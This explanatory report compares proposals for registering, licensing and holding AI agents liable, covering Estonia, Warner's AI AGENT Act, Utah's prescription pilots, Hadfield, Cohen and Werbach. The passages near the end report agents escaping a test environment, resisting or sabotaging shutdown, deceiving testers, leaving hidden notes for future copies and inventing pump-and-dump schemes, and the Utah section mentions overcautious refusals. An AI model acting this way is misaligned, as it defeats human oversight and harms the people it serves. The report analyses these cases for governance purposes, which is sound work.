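The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) explains that it would amend the Public Information Act, which covers access to official information and the state's databases, to let people register a unique agent code. *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026) gives the stated aims as showing whether a person or that person's agent has acted, and ensuring that agents' actions are safe, controllable and connected to a particular person. Supporters called the plan a bold step, and critics called it a PR stunt.

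The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must still approve the bill. As of early December, the cabinet's decision was the latest reported step, so nobody in Estonia can register an agent yet.

The plan changed considerably between June and the autumn.

| | June announcement | Summer design, as Ilves describes it | October draft, as Daily Baltic reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have a code | People, companies and organisations | People, and perhaps companies | Private individuals, at first |
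| Number of agents | Not specified | One or many behind a single code | One per person |
| What the code identifies | The agent | A second, machine identity of the owner | An agent's actions, as distinct from its owner's |
| Limits on the agent | View-only access or a spending cap, for example | Mandates attached to the code | None reported |

The last row matters most for safety. A spending cap of €200 would stop the flight-booking agent from buying a €900 ticket, while a register entry would let an authority find out afterwards whose agent had bought it. A register can provide the third part of the cabinet's aim, the connection to a particular person, but safety and control require limits that somebody enforces.

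Registering codes first is defensible, because a mandate has to name a recipient and Estonia can't extend its permission system to agents until they have some kind of code. Starting with one agent per person also limits the damage if the design is wrong. But the June announcement was supposed to end the choice between giving an agent full access and giving it none, and residents will still face that choice until banks and public services accept mandates for the new codes.

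Like other identifiers, the code doesn't settle who pays for mistakes. If the flight-booking agent picks the wrong date, contract and consumer law determine whether the resident can recover the money from the company that supplied the agent.

### How public services would check an agent's authority

A separate project, Reason Reserve, deals with what happens when an agent with a code tries to use a public service. The Estonian Information System Authority, which runs much of the country's digital infrastructure, started the project in May 2026 with a budget of €1 million and is due to finish it in April 2028. According to the agency's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the AI identity initiative covers how a person or business grants authority to an agent, while Reason Reserve covers how an institution verifies that authority and records what the agent did.

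The project distinguishes between an agent retrieving information, taking an action such as submitting an application, and obtaining an approval or signature. Permission for one should not imply permission for the next. For example, an agent helping with a building permit might be free to collect the owner's records and fill in the form, but need further permission to submit it. The owner might still have to sign in person. Ansper, one of the bill's critics, had raised the same issue by asking how an agent would sign.

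Reason Reserve's principles are close to what the government promised in June. Agents should receive only the rights they need for a task, owners should be able to withdraw those rights, and it should be possible to establish what an agent did and under whose authority. The Authority hopes to reuse existing systems, including Pääsuke, which manages and checks the right to represent someone in connected services. It plans to test the whole sequence on one public service and will decide the detailed architecture after more analysis and testing. If parliament passes the bill quickly, Estonians could therefore have agent codes well before most public services can use them.

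The project will also work out what institutions need to know about agents themselves, as well as about the people and organisations responsible for them. A tax office might only want to know that an agent has a valid mandate from its owner. It might also want to know which company supplies the agent, or whether the software has changed since the owner granted the mandate. The Authority has not yet decided what to require, so Estonia could still record facts about the agent that the register leaves out.

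## The US AI AGENT Act: a federal register and duties of loyalty for consumer agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026. The bill would give consumers' AI agents legal duties towards the people they act for, and make the companies that supply them register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition. It puts more weight on limiting agents than Estonia's register, which would show whose agent had acted but not restrict what the agent may do.

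Warner's main concern is that large technology companies will decide which agents people can use. An online shop could block outside agents and steer customers towards its own agent, which might favour whatever earns the shop most. The bill's official purpose is "to promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs". According to the June press release from his office, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), the bill follows the ACCESS Act, which he has introduced since 2019 to let people choose an outside service to manage their social media accounts.

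The AI AGENT Act has no computing threshold or capability test. Warner addressed dangerous capabilities in a separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency would test frontier models before release and that a public registry would list them. Warner's package therefore contains two registers with different units of regulation, one for models and one for the consumer agent market.

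On 21 July, the day Warner introduced the agent bill, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner used the incident to argue for testing models. He argued for the agent bill by saying that without guaranteed access "the big tech companies" could "dominate" again. The agent bill would have had little bearing on the break-in, because no user had authorised those agents to deal with Hugging Face.

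### From the June draft to S. 5051

Warner asked for public comments on the draft and introduced the bill 22 days later as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

The introduced bill appears to be close to the June draft. Both have the same official title and run to 25 pages, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's (2026) description of the bill matches the draft on platform access, agents' duties, registration and certification. Smaller details may have changed. One figure in the draft, the 14 days a provider would get to fix a security problem, was still in square brackets, which usually means the drafters haven't settled it.

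As of early December, the latest recorded step for S. 5051 was its referral to committee. On 1 October, Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that a Republican had blocked an AI safety bill from Warner, while two of his bills on other subjects passed the Senate. S. 5051 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so somebody will probably have to reintroduce it.

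### The custodial user agent and its duties

The draft covers "custodial user agents", which it defines as software-based agents that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform, within set limits. The user must be able to withdraw that authorisation. The definition depends on the user's permission and doesn't mention models or AI, so a simple program that reorders printer ink could qualify, as could an agent running on a frontier model. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress used a similar term, "custodial third-party agent", for an entity acting on a user's behalf. The 2026 draft instead applies its term to the software and separately defines the company behind it as the provider.

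If a shopper asks an agent to buy running shoes for up to $120, the agent may not spend more than that or pick a worse pair to earn its provider a commission. It must act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person and record its actions in real time. It can use the shopper's data only to do the job, not for advertising or profiling. It may hand the task to another company's agent only if the shopper specifically agrees, and the second agent then has the same duties. The first agent doesn't need this permission to use sub-agents run by its own provider. The shopper can't waive any of these duties, even by accepting terms of service.

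These rules allow some commissions. Warner's office notes in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) that providers could charge users a fee, show ads that don't rely on tracking them, or earn money from affiliate links, as long as the agent doesn't put the consumer's interests below its own.

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that loyalty will be so easy to define. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) points out that shoppers weigh price against things like status and ethics, and that an agent may have to guess how a particular shopper balances them. If it buys the more expensive shoes, it may have misjudged the shopper or favoured its provider, and the purchase could look the same in both cases.

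Because software can't pay a fine, the draft also requires providers to take reasonable measures to keep their agents compliant. A "pattern or practice" of violations by an agent counts against the provider. The effect of a single violation is less clear. One clause requires the FTC to make rules for deregistering any provider whose agent "has violated the duties", without mentioning a pattern, but the section-by-section summary refers to repeat violations.

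The FTC would treat a breach like a violation of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, and would count each affected user separately when setting a fine. If an agent sold the data of 200,000 users, that would count as 200,000 violations. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft doesn't give them a right to sue.

The draft bill also doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The bill doesn't divide that cost among the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider, and it doesn't specify when an agent can bind its user to a contract. It does require a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse and honest mistakes, but this covers only harm to businesses and the government.

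### What large platforms would have to do

A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The draft covers social media, online shopping, personal finance and AI services, among others. Each large platform would have to maintain an interface that lets an agent do what its user could do on the site, such as buy things, post or change account settings. If the platform lets its own agent use its services, it would have to offer competing agents functionally equivalent access. In Goodman's example, an Amazon customer could send an outside agent to shop there. If the customer chose Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to put the customer's interests before Amazon's.

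Platforms could still charge reasonable fees to, for example, an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. They could also set security standards, but would have to file them with the FTC for publication. A platform that turned an agent away under those standards would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem. The provider could also appeal.

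The platform also needs to know that an agent has its user's permission. Within 180 days of the Act becoming law, NIST would have to identify open protocols for this, or write model standards if none exist. The protocols or standards would cover credentials with limited scope, checks on an agent's identity and registration status, immediate revocation, and auditable records. Much of this resembles the delegation tokens that South and colleagues designed. The timetable is awkward because platforms would have to give competing providers documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before NIST's protocols are due.

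Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with a site as if it were the user. The draft makes registration a condition of using the interface, and such an agent would not use it, so its provider would apparently not need to register.

### Who goes on the register

Press accounts differ on what the FTC would list. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* refers to a federal registry of trusted AI agents, while CyberScoop describes a list of companies that provide agent software. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*, which draws on Goodman, describes providers registering their agents. The confusion may have started in Warner's office, whose press releases describe a registry of trusted agents and whose section-by-section summary mentions both a registration process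 for providers and agents "registered with the FTC".

The draft requires a provider to register before any agent it operates or offers uses a platform's interface. The FTC can deregister a provider, and a platform can refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, but no clause requires an entry for each agent. Biometric Update also reads the draft as registering providers, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes registration under the introduced bill the same way. The FTC could still ask providers to name their agents, since it can set uniform terms for registration.

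So although the bill has "agent" in its name, it uses more than one unit of regulation.

| Rule in the June draft | What it attaches to |
|---|---|
| Registration and deregistration | The provider |
| Duties of loyalty, care and privacy | The agent, with the provider responsible for reasonable measures |
| A platform's power to refuse access | The agent, sometimes because of its provider |
| Certifiers' standards | The agent |
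| Permission to act | One user's authorisation of an agent |

Registering companies avoids much of the problem of deciding what counts as the same agent. A provider with 40 shopping agents and a million running instances would register once. If it replaced the model in all of them overnight, the FTC would not have to correct the register. But deregistering the provider would shut all 40 agents out of the interfaces even if only one had misbehaved. A platform can refuse a single agent for repeated fraud or a security failing, but the draft doesn't let the FTC deregister a single agent.

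The draft also treats people who run an agent only for themselves as providers. A person with a home-made shopping agent on a laptop would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large platform's interface. This would put a private person on a government list and come close to registering an individual agent.

Registration would act as a licence to use the interfaces, since unregistered providers couldn't use them. Goodman is uneasy about giving the FTC this power after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies. A company that had displeased the White House might have reason to worry about its registration.

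### Certification after the agent changes

A provider could first register by self-attestation, declaring that it meets the terms. The FTC, or a certification body the FTC recognises, would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't require the provider to wait for the result before deploying its agents, so they might operate for nearly six months based only on its own declaration.

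The certification bodies would publish standards at least as strict as the agents' legal duties and periodically assess whether agents meet them. No provider or platform could own a certifier or supply most of its revenue. But a certifier could still get all its revenue from providers as a group, which would give it some reason to avoid a reputation for strictness.

A certificate in good standing creates a rebuttable presumption that the duties have been met, so the FTC would need evidence to overcome it in a case against a certified provider. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the certificate belongs to the provider or to each agent, because the standards are for agents but the presumption covers all the duties, including the provider's.

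Periodic assessment is meant to make certification cover the agent as it later runs, as well as the version the provider first submitted. But the draft doesn't set an interval, and no clause requires a new assessment after a change of model, a new tool or a build-up of memory. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent bought through a large online marketplace and its provider registered on 1 March. The evaluation would be due by 28 August. If the provider replaced the model on 2 September, the presumption would continue to protect the agent even though nobody had assessed the new model.

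A certifier could close this gap through its own standards, such as by requiring notice of a new model and suspending the certificate until it had run new tests. The FTC might also write such a requirement into its regulations. Under the current draft, though, a certifier that checked once every two years would arguably still be making periodic assessments.

The duties are less vulnerable than the certificate to changes in the agent. If the purchasing agent gains a payment tool in July and uses it against the manufacturer's instructions in August, it breaches its duties even if nobody knew about the tool. The bill has no weight-scope gap for harms of this kind, because a breach depends on what the agent did and not on where the ability came from, but the breach is difficult to discover.

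### Whether anyone can audit an agent's loyalty

Goodman's main criticism is that the technology the bill needs doesn't exist yet. Goodman reads the bill as depending on reliable records of what an agent did and why, a way for users to shut it off, and better security than anyone now has. An agent's written account of its reasoning doesn't reliably show why it acted, and when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of them. Goodman takes Warner's decision to start with a discussion draft as a tacit admission of the problem.

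The criticism applies more strongly to the duty of loyalty than to the duty to keep records. The draft requires only records of actions, which ordinary software can log. For the running shoes, the log would show the pair, the price and the seller, but not whether the agent chose that seller to benefit the shopper or to earn the provider a commission. The legality of the purchase may depend on that reason. The user may also have told the agent to delete the records.

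An auditor might learn more by testing many purchases than by trying to explain one. The auditor could give the agent the same request several hundred times, with and without a commission on offer, and check whether its choices changed. This could reveal a bias without access to the agent's reasoning, although the result would apply only to the model, tools and memory the agent had during the test.

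Goodman doesn't think the bill has to wait for better methods. Goodman argues that being premature is "not fatal" if public institutions can push the technology forward, and cites 2024 testimony by Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, on how Congress could support auditing science and standards. Warner doesn't appear to have answered Goodman publicly. The bill he introduced eight days after Goodman's article still requires auditable records in real time, and it assigns standards work to NIST. In the June draft, NIST's task covers records of what agents do but not methods for testing whom they serve.

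## Registration and licences as a condition of acting in a market

Warner's bill would make a company register before its agents could use a large platform's interface. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University would apply the idea more widely, requiring an autonomous agent to have its own registration before anyone could do business with it. She has also co-written a proposal for something like a professional licence for agents in sensitive work, and another to ban some highly capable agents.

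### Registration as access to courts and customers

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, begins with what a person needs to sue a stranger. People normally sue under their registered names, and legal papers go to the defendant's registered address. A company that registers in a state names someone there to receive them. A supplier with an unpaid bill can therefore sue without finding out who owns the company or which employee placed the order. Hadfield argues that markets depend on this, because trade between strangers relies on contracts that courts can enforce.

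AI agents have no equivalent. Users of the agents available in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's Operator, had to enter their own name and card details for each purchase, so the seller knew who the customer was. But when an agent works alone for several days, signing supply contracts and hiring warehouse space, the other party may not know who the customer is. Hadfield calls it a "glib answer" to say that the user is responsible, since the supplier still has to find the user.

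Hadfield wants agents to have public, durable and traceable identification. What the register must record depends on whom the law makes liable. If the user or developer is liable for everything the agent does, the entry has to link the agent to that person or company and show where to send legal papers. If the law lets agents own property and be sued in their own name, the entry also has to link the agent to its assets. Private companies could run registers too, but Hadfield thinks these would work only between their members and wouldn't help an outsider with a claim against an agent.

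The people who deal with agents would enforce the system. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country, and Hadfield would put a similar duty on anyone doing business with an agent. Without a registration, the manufacturer's purchasing agent could still search catalogues, but sellers would have to refuse its orders. Revoking a registration would act as an "off-switch", even if the regulator had no access to the computer running the agent. Estonia's planned register, as described so far, puts no such duty on sellers.

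An agent could join Hadfield's basic register without an examination, and its registration would have no expiry date. A company's registration similarly remains valid even if the whole staff changes, because it records who answers for the company rather than how the company works. The purchasing agent's registration would therefore remain valid after the model swap on 2 September.

But Hadfield also expects governments to make rules about how agents are trained and behave, and to revoke the registration of agents that break them. For that purpose, it matters whether the agent running on 3 September is still the one that met the rules in March. Hadfield notes that models pose a similar problem, because outsiders who test a company's model over the internet can't easily tell whether the company has modified it since.

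Revoking an agent's registration might not keep what it learned out of the market, because the manufacturer could copy those lessons into a new agent and register that one. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever. Lasting records encourage good behaviour because future trading partners can punish bad behaviour, but they can also drive too much business to a few agents with long, favourable histories. Agents might also erase or falsify their records, and Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents should be allowed to trade them.

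### A professional licence for agents

Registering a company doesn't show that it is competent, so doctors, lawyers and securities brokers also need a licence to practise. Hadfield and Koh suggest that markets may need "a digital analog of occupational licensing" for agents in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure.

Economists often justify licensing professionals on the grounds that clients can't judge their skill. Hadfield and Koh start instead from the gaps in any client's instructions. A human lawyer can fill these gaps using norms shared with the client, but an AI agent pursues whatever goals its training gave it, and even its developer can't be sure what those are. Longer instructions won't necessarily solve this.

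Some of the harm also falls on people outside the contract. Automated trading probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent may all make the same mistake at once, so their errors don't average out. An examiner who tested a single trading agent might find nothing wrong with it, because the danger arises when thousands of agents react to one another.

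To get a licence, a developer might have to show that it had trained and fine-tuned the agent for the field and tested it before release. The agent might also have to work only on approved platforms or disclose information to other agents. Hadfield and Koh don't specify an exam, a pass mark or how long the licence would last, and they leave open how the rules should adapt as agents become more capable.

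A licence based on an agent's training would not cover risks that arise from how the agent is later set up. Suppose a law firm's agent qualifies because its developer trained it to protect confidential information. The firm then connects it to email and gives it one memory for all its clients. The training hasn't changed, but the agent can now leak one client's secrets to another in a way that nobody tested. Restricting the agent to approved platforms would give more protection, because the platform could monitor what the agent does after the change.

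Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses competing private regulators to work out how companies should meet it. A regulator whose methods failed could lose its licence. This should work better for self-driving cars than for legal agents, since accidents are easier to count than pieces of bad advice.

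Licensing can also protect people already in a trade from competition. Hadfield's history of registration includes the medieval guilds, which controlled who could enter a trade and split the gains between their members and the ruler. If lawyers set the standards for legal AI agents, they would decide whether to admit cheaper competitors.

### Utah's trial of automated prescriptions

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, an example of how a state might admit an agent to a licensed profession. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene.

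The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, sets terms for an AI system that renews prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old prescription label. The system checks a national record of dispensed medicines, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose, and the list of about 190 permitted drugs excludes controlled substances.

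Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to take action over unlicensed practice, rather than giving Doctronic's AI a medical licence. The promise held while Doctronic kept to a 12-month agreement, which the state could end at any time. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, such an agreement covers one named company, one described product and one set of tasks. So although *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a medical journal commentary, calls the product an autonomous AI agent, the permission depends on the company, the system and the use together.

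A human licence still has a role, because each prescription carries a physician's name. The Office says in its answers that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". But in the 2025 agreement, the Division promised not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. Once the AI could send renewals straight to pharmacies, a prescription might therefore carry the name of a physician who hadn't reviewed it and whose licence wasn't at risk.

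Utah reduces supervision in stages, as a hospital does with a trainee, instead of setting an exam. It has since approved pilots in which AI can start a treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's system is allowed to write first prescriptions for acne, at prices from $4.99 a month. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

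| Stage | Doctronic's renewals, under the 2025 agreement | New prescriptions, such as Nolla's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Physicians review every decision afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians carry out weekly reviews afterwards |
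| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review at least 10% each month |

The newer pilots can leave the first stage only after reaching at least 95% agreement with physicians and missing no safety stops over hundreds of cases. A severe injury or system failure sends the company back to full physician review. Doctronic's original agreement listed measures such as the rate of agreement with physicians but set no passing thresholds.

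Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, all from stage one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. Because the second physician saw only disputed cases, the second review could only raise the figure. Doctronic would pass Nolla's 95% test only if the 97% figure were used.

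The sample was small, and the reviewers worked with the company. They judged each case on information the AI had collected, so they might not have known about a symptom it failed to ask about. The state has started an independent review. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that no serious safety incidents had been reported, but that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a deliberate attacker could exploit.

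Even a perfect first stage would reveal little about rare harms. If physicians found no serious errors in 250 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 serious errors. Utah later tightened the rule so that each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions before advancing, which helps if the AI handles some kinds of drug worse than others.

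Physicians objected to the trial. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it immediately, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that every refill requires a new judgement about the dose, side effects and other drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill and that the agreement was a "controlled test". In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

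The state conceded some of this in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected but not, for example, a blood test showing that the patient's kidneys can no longer cope with one of them. The office accepted that such information matters most for long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. But it recommended encouraging patients to share their full medical records rather than requiring it, partly because many people in Utah have no regular doctor. It also noted that pharmacists and busy clinics already renew prescriptions with limited information.

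The memo was firmer on liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office wanted Doctronic to remove this waiver and lift the cap for renewals under the pilot. Companies in Utah's programme must now carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure.

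### Why a doctor can learn on the job

A doctor who passes a licensing exam may keep learning for 40 years without taking it again. Regulators can accept this because the doctor remains the same person, and new knowledge usually adds to the old. A doctor who adopts a bad habit also affects only their own patients, and may lose their career if it does serious harm.

Training a model on one task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Both of Hadfield's papers cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code. The model then gave dangerous advice on other subjects, such as suggesting that someone unhappy with their spouse hire a hitman. An examiner who retested only its coding would have missed this. The experiment changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show that a note saved in an agent's memory would have such wide effects. But a false note can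 still mislead every instance that shares the memory.

Doctronic plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. Its physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This might help patients, but the 91% agreement rate was measured before any such tuning, and the additional approvals would include many of the harder cases.

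The 2025 agreement doesn't require Doctronic to return to stage one after changing its model or tuning the system. Later checks might catch a problem, but they could take a long time to do so. If the AI renewed a particular drug 20 times a month and physicians reviewed 5% of renewals, they would see about one renewal of that drug a month. The state can impose extra safeguards or end the agreement, but it first has to know that something has changed.

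Software is easier to retest and correct than a doctor. An examiner can give the old and new versions the same thousand cases and compare their answers, and a correction can reach every copy at once. An agent could therefore keep its licence as it learns if each important change were followed by a new test, although frequent tests would add to the cost.

### Agents that no test could clear

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 *Science* article, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Hadfield, argue that some agents should get no licence because no test could show that they are safe. The article concerns "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms designed to choose plans according to how well each is expected to serve a goal over a long period. The main examples are agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for achieving results.

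If such an agent wants as much reward as possible and people can withhold that reward, it has an incentive to take control away from them, and to deceive them if that helps. A tester could give the agent a real opportunity to escape, but it might do so. If the opportunity were fake, an agent that recognised the test would have a reason to behave until its release. Michael Cohen said in a 2024 podcast interview with Jakub Kraus that tricking agents might work for years and then fail with the first one that saw through the trick.

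Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind. They also propose mandatory reporting and tight government control of the resources needed to make such agents. The ban has no fixed end date, but Cohen told Kraus that it should be relaxed when researchers find a way to establish that the agents are safe.

Regulators would have to decide which agents to ban before anyone built them. Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating the computing power and type of training needed to produce those abilities. Systems that only imitate humans could be exempt. Cohen accepted that computing power is a crude measure and that the ban would stop some harmless agents.

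Cohen says many academics dismiss the argument as speculation without saying which step is wrong. One step open to dispute is the assumption that an agent trained with rewards will try to maximise them by any available means, including tampering with the reward itself. Cohen also told Kraus that the chatbots of 2024 were strong mainly because they imitated human text, and that they were only weak reinforcement learners. The argument is therefore less certain for agents whose abilities come from both imitation and reinforcement learning.

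Tests have also revealed some of the behaviour that worries Cohen. Hadfield and Koh cite one in which Anthropic's Claude tried to leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, and another in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. Testing can therefore expose dangerous tendencies in agents that don't hide them. But a long run of successful tests wouldn't refute Cohen's argument, because it wouldn't show that testing works on agents that do hide them.

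Another objection is that a ban would give up the benefits of very capable agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes recovering some of those benefits with a "Scientist AI", which would develop theories to explain data and answer questions without acting as an agent. It could help researchers, but it wouldn't replace an agent that runs a business.

Using training compute to decide which agents to ban would also bring back the weight-scope gap. Cohen's definition applies to any algorithm designed to choose long-term plans, so it could cover a planning loop built around an existing model. But if that model were below the compute limit, the ban would not apply, even with the loop added. *Position* (2025) makes a similar objection to compute thresholds and argues for rules based on the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously.

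## Making agents answerable in their own name: Werbach's register and the algorithmic corporation

A licence can keep an agent out of a market, but it doesn't compensate anyone the agent has already harmed. Two proposals borrow from company law to provide that compensation. Kevin Werbach of the University of Pennsylvania would let companies register their agents in return for legal protection. A bond would back agents at the highest level of registration. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who drew the distinction between thin and thick identity, would go further and put agents in charge of corporations with their own property, so that a court could take away something the agents need.

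### Werbach's three tiers

A court can do little about a harmful AI agent unless it can find out who is responsible, what caused the harm and what authority the agent had. If money or serious risks are involved, there must also be funds to pay a claim and a way to settle the dispute. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) argues that contract, tort and agency law can't provide all this by themselves for AI agents. Werbach looks for a solution in older systems that made complicated markets easier to follow, such as company registers and the codes that identify securities.

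A company begins to exist in law when someone registers it. Werbach wants registration to do the same for an agent, making it a new category that the law can recognise. Registration would have three levels.

| Tier | What the deployer does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Obtains a unique identifier for the agent | The agent becomes visible to the legal system |
| Standard | Records the agent's attributes | The deployer gets legal protections |
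| Full | Posts a surety bond and adopts a contract for resolving disputes | Money is set aside for claims, with an agreed way to settle them |

Blycha and colleagues list the attributes in the standard tier as the agent's function, its responsible deployer, its data access permissions and how autonomous it is. The purchasing agent's entry might give its function as buying parts, name the manufacturer as deployer, list the stock database among the data it can read, and state which orders it can place without a manager.

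The manufacturer would do this paperwork to get limited liability, which Werbach would use to attract deployers. A company's shareholders can lose the money they invested, but its creditors usually can't take their houses. If the people behind the entity had abused this limit, a court could still "pierce the veil", which means ignoring the limit and making them pay.

A surety bond guarantees payment up to a fixed sum if the person who posted it fails to meet an obligation. Under full registration, the deployer would post the bond through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can release money when certain conditions hold. The deployer would also adopt a Ricardian contract, a legal agreement that both people and software can read.

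*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a similar use of deposits. An agent's provider would register promises that the agent will follow particular policies, and a blockchain or similar ledger would hold the provider's deposit in escrow. At present, a customer's chances of compensation may depend on contracts like those OpenAI and Anthropic used for businesses in mid-2025. With some exceptions, these capped liability at twelve months of fees, or $2,400 for a customer paying $200 a month. Deposits are easiest to administer when software can tell whether the agent has broken a policy, as it can with a $20,000 limit on each order but not with a ban on foolish purchases.

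Werbach's middle tier could leave some victims worse off. Suppose that standard registration limited the manufacturer's liability to $25,000, and that a seller lost $60,000 because of the purchasing agent. The seller would be $35,000 worse off than under a rule that made the manufacturer pay for the whole loss. The bond wouldn't help, because it comes only with full registration. A court would pierce the veil only if the manufacturer had done something to justify it.

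### Whether insurance would sustain the register

Werbach expects the register to support itself without a government mandate, because it would give insurers the information they need. An insurer could look up what an agent does and how much autonomy it has, then match later claims to those facts. It could offer lower premiums for the safer kinds of registered agent. This would persuade more companies to register, which would give insurers more data.

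Insurance has sometimes worked this way for other technologies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how companies adopt safer practices to lower their premiums, and those practices then become industry standards. But insurers have been pulling back from AI. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that existing policies largely don't price in the risk from agents, and that a growing number of exclusions remove it from cover. It also finds that agents appear to be gaining capabilities faster than reliability, which makes them harder to insure.

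A register would supply some of the missing information about agents but would not make them more reliable. It would also be hard to start, since insurers need claims data from many registered agents before they can offer a discount, and companies have less reason to register until they do. Limited liability could attract the first registrants, but a legislature would probably have to grant it, so even a voluntary register would need some help from the state. Insurers also depend on their customers not all having accidents at once, and copies of the same agent might have accidents at the same time.

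### Why Arbel and colleagues want to sanction agents

According to Werbach, the money at stake belongs mainly to the deployer. Arbel and colleagues agree that the law must be able to trace an agent's actions to a human, but they expect people to make this difficult. Anyone who uses an agent risks being sued for what it does, so even honest users have some reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace. Starting another instance of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

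But they think that human liability would be inadequate even if tracing worked perfectly. They imagine a legal system in which a Walmart employee commits murder and only Walmart can be held liable. The company should pay if its managers ordered the killing or ignored obvious warnings, but often no manager could have known. The employee knew about the murder in advance and could easily have chosen not to commit it, so the law also needs a way to influence the employee.

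Arbel and colleagues believe that the makers and users of agents are often in the position of those managers. An agent's goals come from its training data, the examples and rewards its developer used, the standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has saved in memory. No one fully controls or observes all these sources. Training can also teach a model the wrong lesson, just as a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may conclude that the bedroom is fine. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment in which trading agents developed "pump-and-dump" schemes, driving up a price in order to sell, though nobody had asked them to.

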